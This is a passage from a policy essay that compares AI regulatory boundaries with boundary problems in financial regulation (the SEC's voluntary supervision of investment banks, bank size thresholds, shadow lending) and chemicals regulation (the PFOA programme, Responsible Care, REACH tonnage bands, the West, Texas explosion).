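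Limiting coverage to the five fastest-progressing laboratories would keep the state's workload predictable and could include a laboratory with no revenue. But the sixth-fastest laboratory would be exempt however dangerous its models became. The state would also have to measure how fast each laboratory is progressing, which is difficult when much of that progress is in unreleased models.

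## Finance: voluntary supervision, bank size thresholds and lending outside banks

A California rule limited to the five fastest laboratories would leave the sixth free to take over any work the five had to give up. Financial regulators have struggled with this problem for decades. The economist Charles Goodhart argued in *The Boundary Problem in Financial Regulation* (2008) that any rule strong enough to constrain the firms it covers puts them at a disadvantage to firms just outside it, so business moves to those firms.

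### How business crosses the boundary

An appendix to *The fundamental principles of financial regulation*, a report that a group of economists wrote during the financial crisis of 2007–2009, sets out the argument step by step:

1. An effective rule stops firms from doing what they would otherwise choose, which usually lowers their profits.
2. Firms outside the rule can now offer better returns, so they grow faster.
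3. Regulated firms protect their business by opening connected companies outside the boundary.
4. A crisis usually hits the unregulated firms first. Their creditors rush to move money to the protected firms, and the unregulated ones have to sell assets at whatever price they can get, which makes the crisis worse.

A rule about capital, the owners' money that absorbs a bank's losses, shows how the first steps work. Suppose a bank makes $100 million of loans with $5 million of capital and earns $1 million a year, a 20% return on capital (invented figures). If a regulator makes it hold $10 million of capital and its profit stays the same, the return falls to 10%. A lender outside the boundary can still earn 20% on the same loans. So can the bank, if it moves them to a separate company that the rule doesn't cover.

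Before 2007, banks made large-scale use of separate companies to hold mortgage securities. These companies were legally independent, but a bank's reputation would suffer if it let one fail. When the market fell, much of the risk came back to the banks. This surprised many regulators, but according to the appendix, it should not have.

A supervisor who sees no avoidance shouldn't be too reassured, because firms have no reason to avoid a rule that places no burden on them. That may partly explain why no AI developer is known to have deliberately stayed below the EU's compute threshold.

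Regulation can also make firms more profitable, by reassuring their customers or keeping competitors out. Business then moves toward the regulated firms, as some open-weight developers fear it will under the American testing framework.

One remedy is to forbid regulated firms from owning unregulated ones or lending to them. According to the appendix, this probably would not work for long. A foreign bank could lend to hedge funds instead, or the funds could jointly set up an institution that did much of what a bank does. Once enough voters had money in an unregulated business, they would also demand that the government protect it.

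In Britain in the early 1970s, "fringe banks" outside the official controls did much of the lending for property. When the property market collapsed in autumn 1973, the fringe banks collapsed too. The Bank of England felt it had to organise a rescue of the better ones, and in 1979 Parliament extended regulation to all banks. The controls were only part of the reason lending had moved to the fringe banks, so this is not purely a case of avoiding them.

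Regulators are sometimes glad to see business leave the banks they supervise. When foreign banks financed Canary Wharf, a huge office project in London, British bank regulators were relieved that their own banks were not taking the risk. According to the appendix, the aim is to keep the most important institutions from failing, not to prevent every risky loan.

The appendix therefore proposes regulating only firms whose failure would seriously disrupt a key market. A large hedge fund could either accept supervision or shrink. The appendix also proposes placing the boundary where customers are least likely to move across it. For example, regulators could make hedge funds set high minimum investments, so that ordinary savers would not move their money between hedge funds and banks.

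### The voluntary supervision of five investment banks

In 2004 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) started a voluntary programme to supervise large investment banks. It already regulated their broker-dealers, the subsidiaries that trade securities, but had no authority over the parent companies. A broker-dealer could apply to calculate its capital by a different method if its parent company agreed to SEC supervision of the whole group (Government Accountability Office [GAO], 2004). Bear Stearns, Goldman Sachs, Lehman Brothers, Merrill Lynch and Morgan Stanley all joined.

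*SEC's Oversight of Bear Stearns and Related Entities* (SEC Office of Inspector General, 2008) gives two main reasons why the banks joined. The new method treated their capital more favourably, and the European Union threatened to restrict their business there unless an American regulator supervised the whole group. Although the programme was voluntary in the United States, a binding European law gave the banks much of their reason to join.

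The favourable treatment concerned "haircuts", deductions that a broker-dealer makes from its capital in case its securities lose value. Under the new method, a broker-dealer could calculate its haircuts with its own mathematical models instead of the SEC's fixed percentages. *What Did the SEC Really Do in 2004?* (Kwak, 2012) quotes the SEC's estimate that haircuts would fall by about 40% on average. The SEC thus rewarded banks for accepting more supervision by letting them operate with a thinner safety margin.

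In return, each parent company agreed to inspections, regular reports and a documented system for controlling risk. The SEC also expected each company to keep a capital ratio of at least 10% under the Basel standards, international rules for measuring a bank's capital against the riskiness of its assets. The company had to hold enough cash and easily sold assets to get through a year without new unsecured loans.

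A bank could refuse all of this by staying out of the programme or leaving it. Christopher Cox, the SEC's chairman, told the Senate that no law authorised the programme or required the parent companies to meet the SEC's standards for capital, cash or borrowing (Cox (2008), in *Testimony Concerning Turmoil in U.S. Credit Markets*). But a bank that left would have lost the favourable capital treatment and might have faced restrictions in Europe.

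Bear Stearns collapsed in a week in March 2008 while meeting the programme's capital and cash requirements. It had to hold $5 billion in cash and easily sold securities, and early that month it held about $21 billion. The programme assumed that in a crisis a bank might lose its unsecured loans but could still borrow against good collateral. Lenders refused to lend to Bear Stearns even against good collateral. More than a year earlier, the bank had developed a more realistic 60-day test of its cash, which did not assume it could always borrow against collateral.

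The inspector general also found that SEC staff had noticed many of the bank's weaknesses and done little about them:

- Bear Stearns' mortgage holdings had grown for years and exceeded its own internal limits, but the staff did not try to make it reduce them.
- They knew that the bank had borrowed heavily and that its risk managers at times lacked expertise in mortgage securities.
- The SEC approved four of the five banks before it had finished inspecting them.
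- The staff let the banks' internal auditors do critical checks that the programme's rules reserved for external auditors.

The programme had few people for the job. Teams of three monitored each bank, and an office of seven carried out the inspections.

The audit did not try to establish why Bear Stearns failed, and it drew no direct connection between the SEC's oversight and the collapse. The SEC division that ran the programme called the audit fundamentally flawed, but agreed with 20 of the 23 recommendations addressed to it.

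By late September 2008, none of the five was still an independent investment bank with the SEC as its main supervisor. JPMorgan had bought Bear Stearns, Lehman Brothers had gone bankrupt, and Bank of America had agreed to buy Merrill Lynch. Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley were moving to Federal Reserve supervision. The SEC ended the programme. In *Statement of Chairman Cox on IG Reports Regarding CSE Program*, Cox (2008) concluded that "voluntary regulation does not work" and argued that the banks' freedom to leave had made the programme less effective.

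This explanation was convenient for the SEC because it mostly blamed Congress for not giving the agency more power. But compulsory supervision did not work well in that crisis either. Cox acknowledged in the Senate testimony that the programme had copied its measures of capital and cash from commercial banking, where the results were similar. The savings bank IndyMac had a regulator with full legal powers, which also acted too late. The SEC also did not need new powers to finish an inspection before approving a bank.

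Whether supervision is voluntary matters most when the supervisor asks for something expensive, such as selling profitable mortgages, because the firm can leave instead of complying. The SEC never pressed Bear Stearns hard enough to find out what it would do. The staff may have held back because a bank could leave, which is roughly what Cox suggested, but outsiders could not have distinguished this from the staff's own caution.

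### Did the programme make the banks borrow more?

Some people blamed the programme for encouraging the borrowing that made the banks fragile. In August 2008 Lee Pickard, a former senior SEC official, wrote that under the old rules Bear Stearns and other large firms would have needed substantially more capital to borrow as much as they did. The New York Times reported in October that each bank had taken advantage of looser rules, and that the leverage ratio at Bear Stearns had risen to 33 to 1. Several well-known economists repeated the story.

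Lo, a finance professor at MIT, argued in a 2012 review of books about the crisis that the SEC had not loosened any borrowing limit in 2004. The old rules contained a limit of 15 to 1, with a warning level at 12 to 1, but it did not apply to the large broker-dealers, which instead had to hold capital equal to at least 2% of what their customers owed them. Neither test covered the parent companies, whose ratios the newspapers were quoting.

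Kwak replied that the SEC had changed how broker-dealers measured their capital, even though it had not changed the limits. For example, a broker-dealer with $10 billion of capital before haircuts of $4 billion (invented figures) has $6 billion to count towards its requirement. If its haircuts fall by 40%, to $2.4 billion, it has $7.6 billion, although it owns the same securities. It could move the extra $1.6 billion to another part of the group to support more borrowing there.

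Lo and Kwak are therefore both right about the rule, but they disagree about how much it mattered. In 2009 GAO published the ratio of total assets to equity (the owners' money) for four of the five parent companies. A higher ratio means more borrowing.

| Bank | 1998 | 2003 | 2004 | 2006 | 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs | 34.5 | 18.7 | 21.2 | 23.4 | 26.2 |
| Lehman Brothers | 28.4 | 23.7 | 23.9 | 26.2 | 30.7 |
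| Merrill Lynch | 30.9 | 17.2 | 21.8 | 21.6 | 31.9 |
| Morgan Stanley | 22.5 | 24.2 | 27.5 | 31.7 | 33.4 |

All four ratios rose between 2004 and 2007, which fits Pickard's account. But they had also risen between 2003 and 2004, before the programme was operating, and three of the four banks had ratios above 28 in 1998. The old rules therefore did not prevent heavy borrowing. Kwak points out that the comparison with 1998 is not reassuring, because the near-collapse of the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management caused a financial crisis that year.

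Losses can also raise the ratio. A bank with $100 billion of assets and $4 billion of equity has a ratio of 25. If it loses $1 billion, its assets fall to $99 billion and its equity to $3 billion, so its ratio rises to 33 without any new borrowing. Merrill Lynch's ratio was slightly lower in 2006 than in 2004, then rose by almost half in 2007, when the mortgage crisis began. This timing does not suggest that the 2004 rule caused the increase.

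SEC staff told GAO the broker-dealers generally had not used their lower haircuts to take larger positions. Officials at one of the banks said borrowing more was not why it had joined. Sirri (2009), who headed the SEC division in charge, testified that the programme had not reduced the broker-dealers' capital and that none had fallen below a $5 billion minimum. All of these people had reason to defend the programme, but nobody has shown that they were wrong. The change probably made some extra borrowing possible, and Kwak concedes that its effect is unknown.

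The programme set no simple limit on total borrowing. The SEC opposed one partly because it would treat safe and risky assets alike and encourage banks to move assets off their books. The objection is reasonable, but the programme instead relied on the banks' own risk models, which did not account for a general collapse in the mortgage market.

### Size thresholds and Silicon Valley Bank

After the crisis, Congress made stricter supervision compulsory for banks above a certain size. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 set the main threshold at $50 billion in assets. In 2018 Congress raised it to $250 billion, but let the Federal Reserve apply some of the stricter rules to banks with more than $100 billion.

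Silicon Valley Bank had about $209 billion in assets shortly before it failed in March 2023, far above the original threshold but below the new one. The Federal Reserve (2023) reviewed the failure and listed the bank's own management first among the causes. It also found that its supervisors had not fully appreciated the bank's weaknesses as the bank grew larger and more complex, and had not done enough about the weaknesses they found.

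PBS NewsHour's *Fed faults Silicon Valley Bank executives, itself in bank failure* (2023) summarised the review's explanation as extremely poor management, weakened regulation and lax supervision. Michael Barr, who led the review, wrote in a cover letter that a change in supervisory policy had lowered standards, as bankregblog noted in *The Fed's Report on the Failure of Silicon Valley Bank*. This was separate from the change in the size threshold. A regulator can weaken supervision by requiring less of the firms it covers, even if the threshold stays the same.

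American Action Forum's *A Mea Culpa from the Fed*, a commentary from a conservative think tank, disputes the emphasis on the 2018 reform and points instead to inflation and the Federal Reserve's own interest rate increases. Those increases reduced the value of the bonds that banks held, so they certainly contributed. But bank rules exist largely to help banks survive such shocks, and stricter rules might still have helped.

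The threshold alone cannot explain the failure, because the Federal Reserve was already supervising the bank and had found some of its problems. Bear Stearns' supervisors had also seen warning signs but failed to insist on changes. Raising a threshold can remove useful requirements, but supervisors may fail to act on what they learn even if it stays low.

Size thresholds are particularly difficult to apply to fast-growing firms. Barr asked the reviewers to look at the rules for such firms, according to the preface to the Federal Reserve report. A bank that grows by 50% a year more than doubles in two years, and supervisors who plan around its old size may lack the right staff or information when it crosses a threshold. California's revenue test also takes effect late and has a similar problem.

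### Staying just below a threshold

*The fundamental principles of financial regulation* notes that when a rule applies only from a certain size, activities cluster just below that size. Economists can use this clustering to estimate what a rule costs. Alvero, Ando and Xiao did so for the Dodd-Frank thresholds in *Watch What They Do, Not What They Say*, using data on the sizes of American banks. They found that the costs were substantial, but much lower than the banks' own estimates.

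The method assumes that without a threshold, the number of banks would fall smoothly as size increases, because large banks are rarer than small ones. In an invented example, a smooth curve predicts ten banks in the range just below a threshold and eight in the range just above, but there are actually fourteen and four. About four banks have therefore probably limited their size to stay below the threshold. If each gave up $3 billion of assets that would have earned 1% a year, it lost $30 million a year, so it must have expected the rules to cost at least that much.

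This is better evidence than a survey, because a bank that wants weaker rules has a reason to exaggerate their cost but not to give up profitable business. It also confirms that some firms respond to a threshold as the earlier AI example assumed. However, the calculation depends on how well the curve describes what would have happened without the threshold, and a merger can fail to take place for other reasons.

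The method would not work well for AI, because nobody could draw a reliable curve from a few dozen models whose training compute is partly guesswork. Regulators could improve the data by asking developers to report models somewhat below a threshold as well as those above it.

Banks can also shrink for only a few days. Many adjust their accounts before the end of the year to look healthier than they normally are, and SEC staff believed in 2006 that Bear Stearns was doing something similar at the end of each quarter. If a bank with $52 billion of assets sold $3 billion of them on 30 December and bought them back on 2 January, it would fall below a $50 billion threshold measured only at year-end. An average of thirteen weekly figures, including the low one, would still be almost $51.8 billion. For much the same reason, the economists' report recommends using averages when publishing figures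 on banks' cash.

A safety framework that tests a model only on the day of its release has the same weakness, because the developer can change the model or its safeguards afterwards. Repeated checks at times the developer cannot choose would make this harder.

### Mortgage lending outside banks

After 2008, American mortgage lending shifted from banks to companies that make loans but do not take deposits. These companies faced fewer rules than banks, and many had better online services, so either advantage could explain their growth. Buchak, Matvos, Piskorski and Seru tried to separate the two effects in *Fintech, Regulatory Arbitrage, and the Rise of Shadow Banks* (2018).

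They compared places where local banks faced larger increases in regulation with places where the increases were smaller. Banks lost more business where regulation increased more, and non-bank lenders partly replaced them, as Goodhart's argument predicts. A national improvement in technology would not by itself explain this pattern, because it would have helped non-banks in both sets of places.

The researchers then built a model of the mortgage market and used it to estimate that regulation accounted for about twice as much of the non-banks' growth as technology did. This estimate is weaker evidence than the comparison between places, because it depends on assumptions about how lenders compete and how borrowers choose. But clearly a large part of the business moved for regulatory reasons, and some of it would have moved anyway.

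Customers may leave banks because they prefer a new service, so a regulator who sees business leaving might wrongly conclude that the rules are too strict and relax them. Regulators could make the same mistake in AI, where companies may switch to open-weight models because they are cheap and easy to adapt, whether or not closed models face stricter rules.

### Rules for firms and rules for activities

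If business moves to firms that a rule does not cover, regulators can respond by regulating the activity, whoever carries it out. Economists at the Bank for International Settlements, which central banks own, distinguish "entity-based" rules from "activity-based" ones. An entity-based rule, such as a requirement that a bank hold enough capital against all its risks, applies to a firm as a whole. An activity-based rule, such as a limit on the size of a mortgage relative to the value of the house, applies to one kind of business.

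The United States has long had an activity-based rule for loans to buy shares. Since 1974, the Federal Reserve has required investors to initially pay at least 50% of the price with their own money. One regulation covers loans from broker-dealers, another covers banks and other lenders, and a third covers Americans who borrow abroad to buy American securities, so an investor gains little by seeking the same loan from a different kind of lender.

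But staff at the Federal Reserve and two other regulators told GAO that these loans had played no significant part in the growth of borrowing before the crisis. Between 2000 and 2008 the loans never exceeded 2% of the value of the American stock market. Investors found other ways to make the same bet. Large investors could use derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on the price of something else, or borrow against other kinds of securities. Staff at one regulator thought that market developments had made the rules largely obsolete.

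An activity-based rule thus makes it harder to avoid regulation by changing who does something, but people can still avoid it by changing how they do it, so the regulator has to describe the activity broadly enough to include its substitutes. A mortgage limit, for example, is easy to avoid if the borrower can take out a second mortgage or borrow from a foreign bank. *The fundamental principles of financial regulation* suggests letting lenders repossess a house only if they hold a first mortgage on a national register. Lenders would then have a strong reason to stay inside the rules, because they would otherwise lose their security.

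Entity-based rules are still necessary when the danger comes from a combination of activities. Holding mortgage securities, borrowing heavily and relying on short-term loans are more dangerous together than separately, and Bear Stearns did all three. Separate rules for each activity might have allowed the combination. A developer-based boundary for AI has a similar advantage, because it can cover a company's security, internal use and releases together.

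### How far the comparison with AI goes

Goodhart's argument applies to AI wherever safeguards cost money or put customers off. If closed models refuse many legitimate requests, some users will move to models that refuse less. Developers can also copy the banks by putting risky work in a separate company, and a boundary based only on legal ownership will miss some of that work.

In a financial crisis, frightened depositors move their money back to protected banks. A similar return to covered AI models is less likely after a serious AI accident. Hospitals and large companies might move to models with better safeguards, but the most dangerous users, such as someone planning a cyberattack, would still want models without safeguards and so would stay outside the boundary.

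A regulator can welcome a hedge fund that shrinks to avoid supervision, because the fund is then small enough to fail without hurting many other people. But an AI developer with twenty employees can publish a model that helps thousands of attackers. The financial argument for exempting small firms therefore supports exempting weak models more than exempting small developers.

Small financial firms can be dangerous as a group. If hundreds of small funds own the same assets and borrow in the same way, they may all have to sell at once. The economists' report recommends requiring all but the smallest of these firms to report their risks. Many small AI companies similarly build on a few open-weight models, so an overlooked flaw in one model could affect every company that uses it. Testing the shared model would be cheaper than testing every product built on it.

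Bank supervisors also have better information than AI regulators. Banks publish audited accounts in dollars, and examiners work inside the largest banks throughout the year. AI developers have no equally settled way to measure how dangerous a model is, and only a few outside evaluators have access close to an employee's. An AI regulator that adopted a bank-style size threshold would be copying the part of bank supervision that depends most on reliable measurement.

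Governments also have more to offer banks than AI developers. Deposit insurance lets banks borrow cheaply from the public, and central banks lend to them in emergencies, so banks have a reason to accept supervision. In March 2008 the Federal Reserve had to send its emergency loan to Bear Stearns through JPMorgan, because Bear Stearns could not borrow from it directly. Developers that adopt an AI safety framework get no comparable public support. Governments could offer them other benefits, such as contracts or early access to information about threats, but offering weaker safety requirements as the incentive would repeat the bargain of 2004.

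Better access would not be enough on its own. From the summer of 2007 the SEC monitored Bear Stearns' capital and cash every day, but its staff did not make the bank reduce its mortgages or its borrowing. Supervisors find it hard to impose costs while business is good, so the economists' report recommends announcing in advance what will trigger stricter requirements, with several steps instead of a single threshold. OpenAI's decision to rewrite its framework as Astra approached the Critical threshold shows that companies are also tempted to avoid imposing costs on themselves. An outside evaluator would have more influence if the developer had already agreed what it would do after a bad result, such as restricting internal use until it had fixed the problem.

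## Chemicals: voluntary programmes, quantity limits and catch-all rules

In January 2006, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) started a voluntary programme for chemical companies. It concerned PFOA, which factories used to make fluoropolymers, the family of plastics that includes non-stick coatings. According to its *Fact Sheet*, EPA was concerned because PFOA persists in the environment, stays in the human body for a long time, was already in the blood of the general American population, and had harmed the development of laboratory animals.

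### The PFOA programme

EPA asked eight companies to join: Arkema, Asahi, Ciba (now part of BASF), Clariant, Daikin, 3M/Dyneon, DuPont and Solvay Solexis. All eight had agreed by 1 March. They reportedly made or processed most of the chemicals concerned, according to ITRC's *PFAS Reductions and Alternative PFAS Formulations*, guidance from a coalition of American state regulators.

The companies promised to cut PFOA to 95% below its 2000 level by 2010, and to work towards eliminating it by 2015. Both targets applied to factory emissions and to the amount left in products. EPA's *2010/15 PFOA Stewardship Program Commitments* extended them to precursors, which can break down into PFOA, and to similar chemicals with longer carbon chains. Without the clause on precursors, a company could have replaced PFOA with something that turned into PFOA after release.

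All eight companies say they met the targets. Outsiders can only partly check this, because the public reports gave percentages and the companies sent the detailed figures to EPA in confidence. But most of the companies stopped making and importing long-chain chemicals and the others left the business, which is easier to verify than a percentage.

The programme had two gaps. Most companies that stopped using PFOA switched to related chemicals that the programme did not cover, often with shorter carbon chains. By 2011 researchers had reported significantly higher levels of one short-chain relative in water and air. *Perfluoroalkyl and Polyfluoroalkyl Substances in the Environment*, a review of this class of chemicals, gives the switch to shorter chains as the most likely reason. A more recent study, *HFPO-DA and Other PFAS in Air Downwind of a Fluoropolymer Production Plant*, measured another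 replacement in the air near a Dutch factory.

The programme also did not bind companies that had not joined. EPA notes that they may still make, import and use PFOA in the United States. Abroad, production was moving to countries where few producers had made commitments. *Global emission inventories for C4-C14 perfluoroalkyl carboxylic acid (PFCA) homologues* (2014) estimated that worldwide emissions of PFOA and related chemicals with shorter or longer carbon chains rose steadily from 1951 to 2002, fell for a time, and then rose again before 2012. After 2002 the industrial sources shifted from North America, Europe and Japan to other parts of Asia, especially China. The study's high and low estimates differ by a factor of about eight, so it is better evidence for the direction of the change than for the amounts.

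An invented example shows how all eight companies could meet their targets while the world's total hardly changed.

| Tonnes emitted a year (invented) | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| PFOA from companies in the programme | 90 | 4.5 |
| PFOA from other companies | 10 | 40 |
| Replacements from companies in the programme | 0 | 60 |
| Total | 100 | 104.5 |

The members can truthfully report a 95% cut, but PFOA falls by only 55.5% worldwide, and the total amount of all the chemicals rises slightly. Total damage still falls if a tonne of the replacement does less than about 93% as much damage as a tonne of PFOA (55.5 ÷ 60). Substitution can therefore reduce total damage, but the programme's targets did not measure whether the replacements were safer.

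### Did the programme push production abroad?

*Global Disparities in the Regulation of PFASs*, a paper from March 2026, reports that Chinese production of some of these chemicals and their replacements rose while 3M, DuPont and other programme members stopped making the older ones. This fits Goodhart's argument that business moves to firms just outside a boundary. But the shift began around 2002, four years before the programme, so the programme cannot have started it. China's whole manufacturing sector was also growing quickly. The evidence is weaker than for American mortgages, where researchers could compare places with larger and smaller increases in regulation.

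The paper warns that production could move again, to countries in Africa and South-East Asia with weak rules. It cites a forecast that Africa's fluoropolymer market will grow by about 9% a year, from $7.2 million in 2024 to about $11 million in 2029. That would still be tiny compared with the world market, which was worth an estimated $7.9 billion in 2023, according to *Global Inventory of Fluoropolymer Production Plants and Their Associated PFAS Environmental Contamination*.

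The leak in China later seems to have stopped. *Spatiotemporal inventory of PFOS and PFOA in China's air, water and soil* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) estimated that mainland China's PFOA emissions fell from 75 tonnes in 2016 to 0.31 tonnes in 2021. Fluoropolymer factories produced 90% of the 2016 emissions. As emissions fell, the factories adopted substitutes and recovered more of the PFOA they used. Governments added PFOA to the Stockholm Convention, a treaty on persistent pollutants, in 2019, and China put it on a national list of priority chemicals in 2020.

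Ouyang and colleagues do not claim that these rules caused the fall, because they could not separate the effects of policy, technology and the market. Their figures are also disputed. A global inventory by other researchers put China's PFOA emissions at about 120 tonnes a year and still rising in 2020. Ouyang and colleagues reply that a global study could not cover Chinese factory closures and restrictions in much detail, and they point to falling concentrations in a Chinese river basin. If they are right, PFOA nearly disappeared from Chinese factories once the restrictions applied to every producer. But their inventory does not count replacements, and releases of at least one replacement used in Chinese metal plating have increased. Binding rules can reach companies that never volunteered, but if the rules name the same few chemicals, companies can still switch to substitutes.

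### Responsible Care

The American chemical industry wrote its own safety code long before the PFOA programme. In the 1980s, an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and over the decade the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%. Most people did not distinguish between chemical companies, so careful companies suffered for the failures of careless ones. In 1989 the industry's main trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, created Responsible Care and required every member to adopt it.

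The code contained more than 100 management practices but did not specify how much pollution was acceptable. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) points out that a company could satisfy a requirement for "ongoing reduction" of waste by using less paper in its offices. Members assessed their own progress each year. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". When King and Lenox wrote, the association had never expelled a company for failing to follow the code.

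King and Lenox tested whether members reduced their pollution faster than other companies. They used the Toxic Release Inventory, a public register in which American factories must report their emissions of certain chemicals. Their data covered 3,606 chemical plants belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, because some are far more dangerous per kilogram than others. They then compared each plant's emissions with the level expected for its size and branch of the industry.

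Companies that joined were larger, better known and more focused on chemicals. They also worked in more polluting branches and polluted more than other companies in the same branch. After 1990, members improved their relative environmental performance more slowly than non-members.

When King and Lenox compared each company or plant with itself over time, to control for lasting differences between companies or plants, the effect of membership was still negative but no longer statistically significant. This method relies only on companies that joined or left during the period, and few did. King and Lenox therefore warned against asserting strongly that Responsible Care had made things worse. They were more confident that it had not made members improve faster.

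The whole industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period. After 1990, non-members improved faster than before, while members continued at about their old pace. King and Lenox suggest that Responsible Care may have helped mostly by drawing attention to the companies outside it. They also note that members may simply have reported their emissions more carefully, which would make the study's comparison less reliable.

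### The problem of self-selection

Comparing members with non-members is difficult because companies choose whether to join. This self-selection can make a useful programme look harmful or a useless one look effective.

Suppose (with invented figures) that companies with old plants can cut pollution by only 2% a year on their own, while those with modern plants can cut it by 6%. Joining a voluntary programme adds one percentage point to either figure. Eight companies with old plants join because they need the good publicity, and two with modern plants also join. Two companies with old plants and eight with modern ones stay out.

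| | Old plants | Modern plants | Average yearly cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 8 companies at 3% | 2 companies at 7% | 3.8% |
| Non-members | 2 companies at 2% | 8 companies at 6% | 5.2% |

The members appear to do worse by 1.4 percentage points, although the programme helped every one of them. If the companies with modern plants had been keener to join, the programme would have looked better than it was.

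Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, dealt with this by looking for reasons to join that were unrelated to the plant they were studying. For example, if local officials press the chemical company Dow to clean up a plant in New Jersey, joining Responsible Care becomes more worthwhile for the whole company. If Dow joins, its Louisiana plant becomes a member's plant too, although nothing has changed in Louisiana. If pollution at the Louisiana plant varies with this kind of pressure elsewhere, membership itself is more likely to be the cause.

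Economists call such an outside reason an instrumental variable. This one is valid only if improvements at one plant do not spread to others. If Dow's engineers invented a cleaner process in New Jersey and copied it in Louisiana, the method would attribute the effect of their work to membership. The method also cannot be used for companies with a single plant, so Gamper-Rabindran and Finger relied on other instrumental variables for those, such as whether the company had belonged to the trade association before Responsible Care existed.

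They also criticised the earlier study's data. King and Lenox had estimated plant size in some years from a figure on changes in production that companies reported to the government. Companies reported this figure inconsistently. One whose output had fallen by 20% might enter 0.8, 8 or 80, and such errors tend to hide real effects.

The final version of the research, published in 2013, covered 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 companies from 1988 to 2001. It found that membership in Responsible Care raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% on average, and its pollution relative to size by 15.1%, compared with similar plants outside the programme. The average plant was cutting its pollution by about 4% a year, so the increase offset three to four years of reductions. An earlier draft with fewer plants found no clear average effect, which suggests that the exact figure depends a good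 deal on the sample and method. Neither version found that the programme reduced pollution on average.

King and Lenox suggest that a safety code could increase pollution because membership worked like insurance. A company accused of carelessness could reply that it followed the industry's accepted practice, and outsiders found it harder to tell good companies from bad ones, so members had less to fear from polluting. There is some evidence that the code protected reputations. Barnett and King (2008) found that after the industry created Responsible Care, an accident at one member did less harm to other companies.

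The code did better on accidents than on pollution. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) applied a similar method to 2,963 plants in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*. They reported there and in *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?* that membership made accidents less likely. A plausible reason for the difference is that an explosion injures a company's own workers and destroys its own equipment, while pollution mostly harms other people. If so, voluntary codes work best where companies already have a strong interest in preventing the harm.

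### What the audits changed

From 2005 the association required outside auditors to certify every member, as critics had urged for years. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (2019) compared members with non-members at 821 plants between 1996 and 2010, before and after the change, and found no statistically discernible effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic, in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, studied 1,136 plants over the same years and found no statistically significant effect on accidents.

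The audits may have had some effect despite this result, because accidents are rare and a modest improvement would be hard to detect. But the auditors were certifying a management system, and a company can have a well-run system and still pollute heavily. Certification remains part of the programme, which had 190 member companies in 2023, according to Chemical Processing's *American Chemistry Council’s Responsible Care Hits Milestone* (2023).

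King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, through which American nuclear companies inspect one another's plants. The institute had fewer members, they competed less, and a government regulator backed it. The institute twice gave its findings about a plant to the regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown. An outside audit of an AI developer under the White House Accord would be closer to Responsible Care's certification, since the administration announced no means of enforcing it.

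### Counting tonnes

Governments often regulate chemicals by quantity. Under the European Union's REACH regulation, in force since 2007, a company must register a chemical if it makes or imports at least one tonne of it a year. The more it makes or imports, the more it must find out about the chemical's dangers.

| Tonnes a year, per company | What the company must submit |
|---|---|
| Less than 1 | No registration |
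| 1 to 10 | Basic information on properties and hazards |
| 10 to 100 | More tests, and an assessment of how to use the chemical safely |
| 100 to 1,000 | Longer-term studies, or proposals to carry them out |
| 1,000 or more | The fullest set of studies |

REACH counts tonnes separately for each legal entity. A company that makes 12 tonnes a year is in the 10-to-100 band and has to do the extra tests and the safety assessment. If two companies make 6 tonnes each, both are in the lowest band and neither has to do them, although people and rivers are exposed to the same 12 tonnes. The two companies could have the same owner. Thirteen companies making 0.9 tonnes each would produce 11.7 tonnes without registering anything.

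If a business splits, each company needs its own registration and pays its own fee. REACH also requires companies that register the same chemical to submit their data together. If a third company makes 50 tonnes of the chemical, it has to supply the extra tests, and regulators then have the results for everyone's product. The gap is therefore widest for chemicals that only small producers make. California's SB 53 has a similar gap, because it combines the revenue of affiliated companies but not their computing power.

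Counting by company is practical because each company knows how much it makes but may not know how much its competitors make. It also keeps the cost of testing roughly in proportion to sales. But tonnage is a proxy for exposure and has little to do with how poisonous a chemical is. REACH partly corrects for this by letting regulators ban or restrict a chemical at any tonnage once they have identified it as dangerous enough. Quantity mostly determines how much a company must find out about a chemical, much as Heim and Koessler want training compute to determine which models developers test.

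### The explosion at West, Texas

A quantity limit has no effect on a substance that is not on the list it covers. On 17 April 2013, a fire broke out at the West Fertilizer Company in West, Texas. About twenty minutes later, some 30 tons of ammonium nitrate fertiliser exploded, killing 15 people, 12 of them emergency responders, and injuring more than 260. In its 2016 final report, the US Chemical Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates such accidents, examined the rules that might have prevented the explosion.

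| Rule | Did it cover the fertiliser? | Why, or what went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| EPA's risk management rule | No | The fertiliser was not on its list |
| The workplace safety agency's rule for highly hazardous processes | No | The fertiliser was not on its list, and the rule exempted retailers |
| The same agency's older standard on explosives | Yes | Its title gave fertiliser sellers little reason to think it applied to them |
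| Homeland Security's rules on dangerous chemicals | Yes | The company had not reported its stock |

EPA had drawn up its list mainly for chemicals that are poisonous or catch fire easily. Ammonium nitrate fertiliser can explode in a fire, but it did not fit either description because it is fairly stable in normal conditions and does not burn by itself. The company had filed a risk plan with EPA for another product, ammonia gas, which was on the list, but the plan did not cover ammonium nitrate.

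The exemption for retailers made some sense for a shop that stocked a few bags. But it depended on who bought the product, so a business that sold mainly to farmers could qualify with tons of hazardous material on site.

Lowering the thresholds in the two main safety rules would not have helped, because neither rule covered the fertiliser in any quantity. The Board asked EPA to add the fertiliser to the risk management list. It asked the workplace safety agency either to add the fertiliser to the list for highly hazardous processes or to revise the older explosives standard to make clear that it applied. These changes would fix the problem for this fertiliser, but not for other substances that officials had not thought to include. Coverage is also not enough by itself, because a company that doesn't know about a rule, or doesn't report what it has, can go unregulated in practice.

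### A ban by purpose

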